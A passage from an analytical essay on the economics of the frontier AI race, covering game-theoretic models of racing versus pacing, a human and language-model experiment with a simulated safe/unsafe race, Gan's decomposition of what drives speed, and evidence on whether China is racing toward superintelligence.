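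Faster safety research favours pacing. It makes racing less dangerous, but its larger effect is to reduce the growth firms lose by staying within the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and the upper from 0.10 to 0.04, so at a hazard of 0.08 only pacing would last. Fudenberg and Koh treat *g* as given, but frontier AI companies do much of the safety research themselves and can slow it by withholding people and compute.

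A slowdown can also come too late. Models that a firm has already built stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.08, two equally capable firms would stop and wait up to about 2.3 years for this. If safety needed longer to catch up, they would keep racing, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. The same firms would have paced had they started at the threshold.

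Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate where real companies fall in this scheme, although *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calibrates a related model. Nobody has measured *g* or *h*, so nobody can say which row of the table describes OpenAI and Anthropic.

### When rivals can't see each other

AI companies use their best models internally before anyone outside knows what those models can do. Fudenberg and Koh add this as a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. The rival first sees the capability when it is deployed, so a firm can race in secret during the lag. By the time the rival responds, the first firm has a lasting lead, which restores the greed term. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails with any lag, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short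 enough.

With the numbers used above, the longest tolerable lag is about 8 years at a hazard of 0.08, 2 years at 0.06 and 5 months at 0.052, so secrecy does the most harm when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to begin with. These lags are long because the example assumes that profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race. If every rate in the example were ten times higher, the tolerable lags would be ten times shorter, and the 2-year lag would become about eleven weeks. Frontier AI companies are growing at closer to the faster rates. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the actual lag by giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models.

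Monitoring rivals more closely doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop only once, permanently, and that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is high, two rational firms very probably stop. At intermediate levels, both outcomes are possible, and better monitoring can at first make matters worse. A firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped loses less by waiting, so each prefers to stop second. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first is safe again.

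That paper opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If they meant what they said, both men were describing the middle row of the table, though neither risked anything by saying it.

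*Racing to the Precipice* and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* concern different kinds of information, though the first seems to recommend secrecy and the second openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning how close they are to each other makes teams more tempted to take shortcuts. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival that breaks from the common pace because they learn that it has done so. An inspector who reported only whether a company was keeping to an agreed speed would provide the second kind of information and little of the first.

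### Does the number of firms matter?

Most of these results concern two firms, but at least half a dozen compete at or near the frontier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so artificial general intelligence arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

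They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from reaching artificial general intelligence only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

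An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose the prize is worth 1, a catastrophe costs every firm 5, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever builds the system. Building it has an expected value of 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so a firm that could decide for the whole industry would refuse. But if four rivals are going ahead regardless, a fifth firm expects −1.5 if it stays out and −1.36 if it joins, because joining gives it a one-in-five chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe. The argument fails if the extra competitor adds much danger of its own. In this example, the firm would do better to stay out if joining raised the chance of catastrophe by more than about 2.7 percentage points. Tan's result for two states has the same weakness.

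Self-interest could therefore explain the apparent hypocrisy of executives who warn of catastrophe while spending billions to go faster. Their firms would gain from a rule that stopped everyone, and Bueno de Mesquita points out that they need not be public-spirited to support one. So Sacks's charge of regulatory capture could be right that these firms are selfish but wrong about the rules they want. A company may selfishly want a rule that lets it escape a race with a negative expected value, or one that shuts out start-ups, but only the second harms the public. The model also implies that if one firm credibly promises to go slowly, others should slow as well.

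More money for each firm always brings artificial general intelligence closer, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. Dziuda says that when there are few competitors, extra resources may leave them room to work on safety as well as speed. Limiting compute could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three co-authors, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, two rivals are the most dangerous arrangement, and adding competitors makes everyone more careful. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make a player stronger in the contest that follows, but if the loosest version passes an unknown limit, everyone is wiped out.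 When the prize is small compared with the value of survival, a player's incentive to loosen its restrictions is roughly proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. That comes to 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The incentive falls because a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins in a crowded contest.

The two models differ in what firms give up for safety. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms fund safety and speed from the same budget, and splitting the industry leaves each firm with less to spend. In Polborn's model, the only downside of restrictions is a weaker product. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually raise the danger in their model, but can lower it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. They recommended encouraging teams to merge. On balance the models probably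 support that, but the case is weaker than it would be if fewer teams were always safer.

Polborn's other main result is that only the preferences of the player that values victory most determine which levels of restriction can last. Every player ends up with the same restrictions, because one that is more careful than its most reckless rival weakens its product without making anyone safer. Polborn recalls Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who at first thought Nazi slavery preferable to any risk that a test would ignite the atmosphere, but later accepted a calculated risk of just under three in a million. In Polborn's model, a company run by someone with Compton's original view would still match its most reckless rival's restrictions if it stayed in the race.

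### People in a simulated race

All these models assume that the players reason well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each played as a company competing against another person's and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

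A Safe choice advanced the company by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in each round, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When the game ended, the player who was ahead won 100 points, or the two players split them if they were level. A winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. This risk was proportional to their share of Unsafe choices, and reached its maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% if they had never played Safe.

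Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. People's taste for risk, measured beforehand in a separate gambling task, did not predict how they played. The 10% version, which the researchers added later, did differ. The paper is inconsistent about the direction, but its regression estimates suggest that people chose Unsafe more often when the risk was low.

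The payoffs suggest why a maximum of 90% was hardly more of a deterrent than 60%. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a player can expect:

| Play over nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe choice against an always Safe rival | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Two players who always choose Safe do well, but each could nearly double their winnings by choosing Unsafe once at the right time. That player would finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize, with little added risk even in the harshest version of the game.

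The clearest pattern in the data was that players were more likely to play Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high as after a Safe move, controlling for the player's own last move and position. This fits the idea that people cut corners partly in response to each other. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the pattern only after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn that the association doesn't prove one move caused the next.

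The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. In the paper's most detailed analysis, being behind was linked to more Unsafe play among pairs who had both just played Safe, but the link was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, being behind was, if anything, linked to less Unsafe play.

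The game also leaves out the most important danger in the economic models. A setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model ends both firms' profits. So the experiment can't show whether people would hold back to avoid a shared catastrophe. Most participants were strangers playing for a short time, 44% of them from South Africa. They had no investors or regulators and couldn't talk to each other.

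### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game. The researchers behind the human experiment are co-authors. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Of the seven models compared, GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

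GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but it played differently from people. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves, the human players appeared in all eleven groups, while over half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. The other models mostly kept to a narrow style. For example, games played by Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always began with both sides playing Safe. The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of how people and Claude Sonnet 5 played, but the gap between the players was a stronger predictor for GPT-5-nano.

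Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, and adding players had no consistent effect. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When given a one-sentence instruction to play an executive with a strong appetite for risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this most thoroughly with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When players were shown the consequences of each choice for the current round, the rate of Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed. If an AI company used such simulations to predict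 its rivals, the results would depend more on how it worded its prompts than on how those rivals behave.

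## How much of the speed comes from the prize

Fudenberg and Koh explain when profit-seeking companies would race, but not how much each reason for haste contributes. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate the contributions of three reasons. A company is impatient, because money next year is worth less than money now. It ignores the danger that its speed creates for other companies. It also wants to beat them to a commercial prize. In Gan's main calculation, the prize matters most, as people who blame greed would expect.

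### Eighteen months at full speed

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies has its own AI models and compute, and decides once what share of that compute to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. In the baseline, racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of a catastrophic loss of control during it is 75%.

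Delay lowers that chance only because safety researchers use the time. At the assumed rate, a year of their work cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. But a slower company also keeps each dangerous model in use for longer, which adds to the risk, and this would be the only effect of delay if safety research achieved nothing.

A company also gains less time by slowing down than one might expect. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling the compute spent on research only doubles the pace. A company that spends *x* percent of its compute on capability research then finishes after *T* months, where

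2^(*T*/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) × √(50/*x*).

At *x* = 50, the equation gives the assumed 18 months. At *x* = 25, the bracket is 1.83 and the square root is 1.41, so the right-hand side is 3.59 and *T* is 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore delays the finish by only 4.1 months. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that the delay would be 7.5 months if compute did not grow. Growth shortens the delay because the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

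### What makes a company accept another month

Gan's central quantity is the "hurdle", the fall in cumulative hazard that makes a company accept one more month of delay. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole takeoff. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Finishing a month sooner is worth about 2.75% of a racing company's expected payoff. Getting the payoff earlier accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, because the company discounts the future at 3% a year. The other 2.5 points come from better odds of winning the prize, which Gan assumes is worth three times what each company would end up with anyway. If that minimum is 1, a company with a one-in-three chance at the prize expects 2 in all, 1 guaranteed and 1 from the prize. Finishing a month sooner raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which adds about 0.05,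 or 2.5% of the 2.

A catastrophe at any of the three companies would wipe out all of them, so each has some reason to wait. But a company that waits alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by waiting together, and it ignores the benefit to the other two. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

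Gan divides that hurdle into three parts. In the formulas, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *N* is the number of companies, *κ* is the effect of a month's lead on the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the companies' total value at the end. Gan sets *π* at one half.

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | *r* | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
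| Contest for the prize | *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 7.5 |
| Total | | 8.3 |

If a common rule set the same research share for all three companies, the hurdle would be only 0.25%. Waiting together removes the whole hazard without changing any company's odds of winning the prize, because someone wins it at any pace.

### Removing one force at a time

Gan then calculates how fast the companies would go with only one of the two competitive forces. The 37 months in the table come from the arrival formula.

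| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule maximises the companies' own profits and ignores everyone else's losses. So even entirely selfish companies would spend nearly six years on the takeoff if they all had to follow the rule. With these numbers, each could expect more than three times the payoff it would expect from racing.

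Even with a research share of 0.06%, a company would end up using more compute for research than it had in total at the start, because its compute would grow about 2,900-fold in 69 months. Gan takes this growth as given. Investors seem unlikely to pay for nearly six years of doubling while the companies devoted so little of their compute to improving their models.

Foreign rivals would probably make such a long delay impossible. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the best common rule uses 7.7% of compute for research and leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. That is still far below 75%, but the limit removes most of the benefit of the slower pace.

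Removing only the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if Gan first removes the hazard externality, by making each company count the losses its own research imposes on the other two, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33% with the contest still running. Removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

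The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. If a company ignores two thirds of the harm it does, the hazard must fall three times as much before the company will give up any private gain, including a better chance at the prize. Of the 7.5% that Gan assigns to the contest, 5 percentage points exist only because each company ignores the others' losses. Without that externality, the hurdle would drop from 8.25% to 2.75%.

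Gan's externality is also narrow, because it covers only what the other two companies would lose. If a catastrophe cost the world 100 times what it cost one company (an invented figure), a company that had to count the whole loss would accept a month's delay for a fall in hazard of about 0.08%. That is lower than the common rule's hurdle, even though the prize is unchanged. So a large prize produces a dangerous race only if the companies don't bear most of the harm.

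### The contest as a remainder

The prize explains less of the race when AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation for a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed:

| | Full-speed risk 75% | Full-speed risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Racing hurdle, a month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Part of the gap that closes if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Part that closes if the externality goes first and the contest second | 39% | 20% |
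| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the hazard externality explains more of the gap than the contest does, on average.

Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on research, then sets the strength of the contest to make that their best choice. These shares therefore depend on an assumed speed, not on observations of how customers reward a company that is ahead. Gan attributes to the contest whatever part of the hurdle impatience and ignored danger can't account for. At a 75% risk, those two supply only 0.75% of the 8.3% hurdle, so the contest has to supply the rest. Gan acknowledges that the assumed speed largely determines the contest's share.

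This tells us little about the market, as the fitted contest strengths show. At a 75% risk, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. At 25%, the contest's part of the hurdle shrinks to about 1% a month, and the same head start multiplies the odds by about 1.12. Customers have no reason to care less about who is ahead when AI is safer. The fitted strength falls because companies facing less danger need less of a reason to go fast.

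A remainder can also include motives other than a commercial prize, such as the hope of curing diseases or an executive's wish to be first. Optimism is probably the most important. Gan's companies all know the risk is 75%. If they thought it was 10%, another month of delay would be worth only 0.63% to them, less than the 0.75% that comes from impatience and ignored danger alone. They would then exceed the assumed speed even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are between 5% and 10%. Those surveys didn't ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous, but an executive who estimated its risk similarly wouldn't need a prize to go fast.

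### How well the inputs hold up

Four of the inputs are judgments from the AI Futures Project's article: the 18 months, the 75% risk, the three companies, and a 40% risk under strict regulation. The group offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Its 40% was the risk under a system in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, but Gan uses it as the risk after a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. That choice determines how much safety researchers are assumed to learn in a month, and so how much a delay is worth.

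The assumed research share is less of a problem. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, so research took about 60% of the combined amount. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so the research share may be lower. If Gan assumes a racing share of 25% or 75% instead of 50%, removing the contest first still closes 90% or 92% of the gap.

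The results are much more sensitive to how strongly the market rewards a lead. If that reward were half as strong as in the baseline, racing companies would use 8% of their compute for research and the takeoff would last 29 months. If it were twice as strong, they would use 95%, the most the model allows, and the takeoff would last less than 15 months. Adding a fourth company has the same effect as doubling the reward, while with only two companies the takeoff lasts nearly 28 months.

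In several cases no contest strength makes the assumed speed an equilibrium:

- The full-speed risk is below about 11.8%.
- The takeoff at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.
- The risk after a year's pause would still be above about 49%, which means that safety researchers learn slowly.
- More than about 79% of the hazard comes from having models in use and not from training stronger ones.

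The fit fails for different reasons in these cases. When the risk is low, companies would exceed the assumed speed even without a prize. In a short takeoff, the same danger falls within fewer months, so each month of using a dangerous model carries more risk. With a 9-month takeoff, a company whose rivals spent half their compute on research would do better by either almost stopping or racing at full speed. If Gan keeps the contest at its baseline strength in that case, the companies race at full speed, so the prize still rewards speed even though the fit fails. A takeoff that short is plausible, since the median forecasts that Gan quotes from the AI Futures Project run from 9 to 18 months.

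The companies in Gan's model also get no benefit from sales made before the takeoff ends, whereas real companies need this year's revenue to pay for next year's compute. Counting that revenue could make the modeled companies move faster, because customers prefer the best AI, or slower, because chips used for research can't serve customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* makes a good case that the prize and the ignored danger reinforce each other, but this omission makes its percentages a poor guide to how much of the actual race comes from either.

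### Wanting the prize and fearing its loss

Suppose that someone measured the contest's strength perfectly. People who blame greed and people who plead necessity could both still claim the result.

In Gan's contest, a company's chance of winning depends only on how far ahead or behind it finishes. With two companies in the baseline contest, a month's lead raises that chance from 50% to 51.9%, and a month's lag lowers it to 48.1%. The 1.9-point gain is part of the greed term and the equal loss is part of the fear term, so a stronger contest raises greed and fear equally.

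The prize is the difference between winning and losing. In the baseline, the winner ends up with 4 and each loser with 1, so the prize is 3. One chief executive may value the company at 1 today and hope to gain 3. Another, whose investors have already paid a price that assumes victory, may value it at 4 and fear losing 3. Gan's equations are the same for both, so both would choose the same speed. Anthropic's prospectus could also be quoted as evidence of either greed or self-protection, since Mowshowitz finds that recursive self-improvement is both the core of its business plan and its defence against rivals.

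Knowing that the rivals would go slowly wouldn't make the two executives act differently either. If the other two companies kept a promise to go at the slow common pace, the third would still have a two-in-three chance of losing, and an executive who loved winning and one who hated losing would both want to improve those odds by speeding up. The companies in this model choose their speed only once, so they can't deter cheating by speeding up in response, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. But both executives would prefer an enforced common rule to the race.

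AI executives with different motives might disagree about a rule that reduced the prize itself. An executive who only fears a rival's victory could accept a rule that stopped anyone from winning, but one who wants the prize would have a reason to fight that rule even if it applied to every competitor.

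## Whether China is in the race that American leaders describe

An American law could bind every American company, but Chinese companies could ignore it. The case against slowing down therefore depends on the premise that if the United States stops, a rival will build the most advanced AI anyway. American officials treat this as obvious. In June, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played clips of Bessent saying that China was second in AI and "trailing substantially", and of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

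American leaders describe a race in which Chinese companies are close enough to win and the Chinese government is trying to win. There is much better evidence that the companies are close enough than that the government is trying.

### What Beijing wants from AI

China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI in factories, laboratories, schools and hospitals. Its most urgent aims are to grow the economy and ease the country's demographic problems. As Transformer points out, it never mentions artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this commits the government to very little. The phrase may also sound more ambitious in English than in Chinese, where the term is closer to "general-purpose AI".

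China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those technologies made whole economies more productive over decades, and the first country to have them did not shut others out. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. He thinks the party's view of AI has changed little in six years.

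Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of frontier AI at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke reached a similar conclusion in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025). They found that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that artificial general intelligence was imminent and thought current methods probably wouldn't be enough to reach it. They also saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

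A government could leave its real ambitions out of its published plans, so its actions are better evidence. Transformer finds no concerted effort to bring China's compute under central control, which a state project to build such AI would need. Beijing also limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to favour Chinese chipmakers, even after Washington had relaxed its own controls on them. A government that expected the contest to be over in two or three years would be unlikely to turn away the chips it needed to win. However, Paul Triolo expects the government to help allocate the country's scarce capacity for making advanced chips, in a set of reports on July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). That is ordinary industrial policy in China, but a state that already allocates chips could later send them all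 to one project.

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, notes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion since its founding, including its stock-market listing. Chan thinks Chinese companies are competing mainly to make AI cheaper to run, to get more people to use it, and to build it into cars, phones and robots.

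But that doesn't show what they would do with more money and chips. A company that can't buy enough compute has to work on efficiency whether or not it wants to build superintelligence, and Chan himself attributes the Chinese approach partly to necessity.

### Companies with larger ambitions

Some Chinese company heads talk much as their American counterparts do. Chan names DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu as two who discuss artificial general intelligence openly. In January, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), the speakers included the heads of Zhipu and Moonshot and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent.

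Chinese laboratories may mean something more modest by artificial general intelligence than Americans do. Alvin Wang Graylin, who reported from Shanghai, found that they define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. But OpenAI also defines it by the economically valuable work it can do. AI that can do human work can also do AI research, so a company could start on recursive self-improvement without setting out to dominate the world. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese interest in that route, but adds that China "on current assessments, is not close".

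The government is also more involved in these companies than its plans suggest. Graylin says the state now owns part of DeepSeek, and that the company's valuation partly reflects an expectation of state support. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. The heads of the laboratories told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing their models, so the idea may still be contested. Anthropic says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

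China has several companies that would like to build something close to superintelligence, and a government that would probably help if they looked likely to succeed, but this does not amount to a national race for superintelligence.

### How far behind China is

Most recent estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. China makes the best open models and the United States the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Measured this way, it grows by a day every day until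 the next strong open model appears.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the length of tasks a model can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from tests with secret questions.

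| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task, open and closed models | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Computer security, open and closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
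| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka | Best open model, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident. All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so American companies may be further ahead than the table suggests, though Chinese companies also keep some of their best models closed.

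Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a difference of just 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. The *Global Times* cited this figure in September as proof that American companies had reason to be anxious. But a small difference in scores can take a long time to close if scores are rising slowly, so the figure is a poor guide to how many months would be lost in a slowdown.

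The gap in compute is much larger. Anthropic cites a study that found the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. Engineers told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese companies therefore still train their leading models mostly on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through partners outside China. Huawei is trying to make up for its weaker chips by linking up to 8,192 of them into one system. Graylin thinks this will help with training but do much less to make finished models cheap to run. Chinese contacts told him that the country was about five years from having its own usable machines for making the most advanced chips.

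### If the leader slows, does the follower?

Chinese companies can stay close with so much less compute partly through distillation. The developer of a weaker model sends a stronger one huge numbers of questions and tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The weaker model learns from results that took the stronger model's developer a great deal of trial and error to achieve. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

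In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

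How much China depends on distillation is disputed. Anthropic counts it among the main reasons for the narrow gap, but Chan calls it "likely only a partial factor", because distillation has limits and American AI leaders recognise real innovations in Chinese companies' technical reports. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, since those companies undercut its prices.

A simple model shows why the answer matters. Suppose China stays six months behind while both countries advance at the same speed. Chinese companies could reach a fraction *u* of that speed with nothing to copy. Copying supplies the rest, and it helps more the further behind they are. If the gap is *G* months of progress at today's American speed, Chinese companies advance at

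*u* + (1 − *u*)*G*/6.

At *G* = 6 this equals 1, the American speed. If American companies slow to a fraction *s* of today's speed, Chinese companies at first keep going and the gap narrows. But then they have less to copy, so they slow as well. The two countries advance at the same speed again once the gap reaches

*G* = 6(*s* − *u*)/(1 − *u*).

China overtakes the United States only if the United States slows below the speed China could reach alone.

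| Chinese speed with nothing to copy (*u*) | United States halves its speed | United States stops |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | The lead shrinks towards 2 months | China draws level after 11 months |
| 50% | The lead shrinks towards nothing | China draws level after 8 months |
| 75% | China overtakes after 17 months | China draws level after 7 months |

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt, which fits the first row best. But nobody has measured *u*, and it could rise. A Chinese company that had caught up might use its own AI to speed up its research, and the government might give it more chips.

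### How the story could come true

Ó hÉigeartaigh's main worry is that talk of a race will persuade the Chinese government to join one. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls it a "dangerous fiction". Repeating it could set off a security dilemma. If American leaders keep saying that the winner will dominate everyone else, and restrict China's chips for that reason, Chinese leaders may decide that they must not lose. They might then concentrate the country's compute in one project, which Americans would take as proof that they had been right.

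American pressure has changed Chinese policy before. After Washington imposed sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for". Loke, writing in the reports by Graylin and colleagues, traces China's effort to make more of its own chips to that period. American rhetoric alone may also have some effect. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opened by declaring a race for "global dominance", and a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

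The ZTE case is the stronger of the two, but Xi was reacting to sanctions that threatened to ruin a large Chinese company, not to a speech. American companies and officials have been warning about a Chinese race since 2017, and Beijing still hasn't begun the project they describe, so the prophecy has not yet fulfilled itself. A sudden show of American strength, such as AI that could disable Chinese weapons, might do more to persuade Beijing to begin than nine years of warnings have.

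"Fiction" is also too strong a word for the whole story. It fits the claim that Beijing has a plan to win a race to superintelligence, but Chinese companies are trying to match the best American models, and the best of these companies are months behind. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept in The Wire China that some rivalry over AI is inevitable for now.

### How China heard the calls to slow down

Chinese officials and state media treated Amodei's September essay mainly as a plan to hold China back. Stan reports that the Commerce Ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and that all parties should work together.

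Several experts the *Global Times* consulted noticed the same contradiction. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei thought a global slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wanted to restrict China's access to chips and widen the American lead. Speaking to ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States sought China's help while limiting its access to compute.

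Others doubted that the Americans were sincere. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Qi that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Bessent makes the same accusation against China. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade thought the safety warnings gave American companies a face-saving excuse for huge investments that had not yet produced an overwhelming lead.

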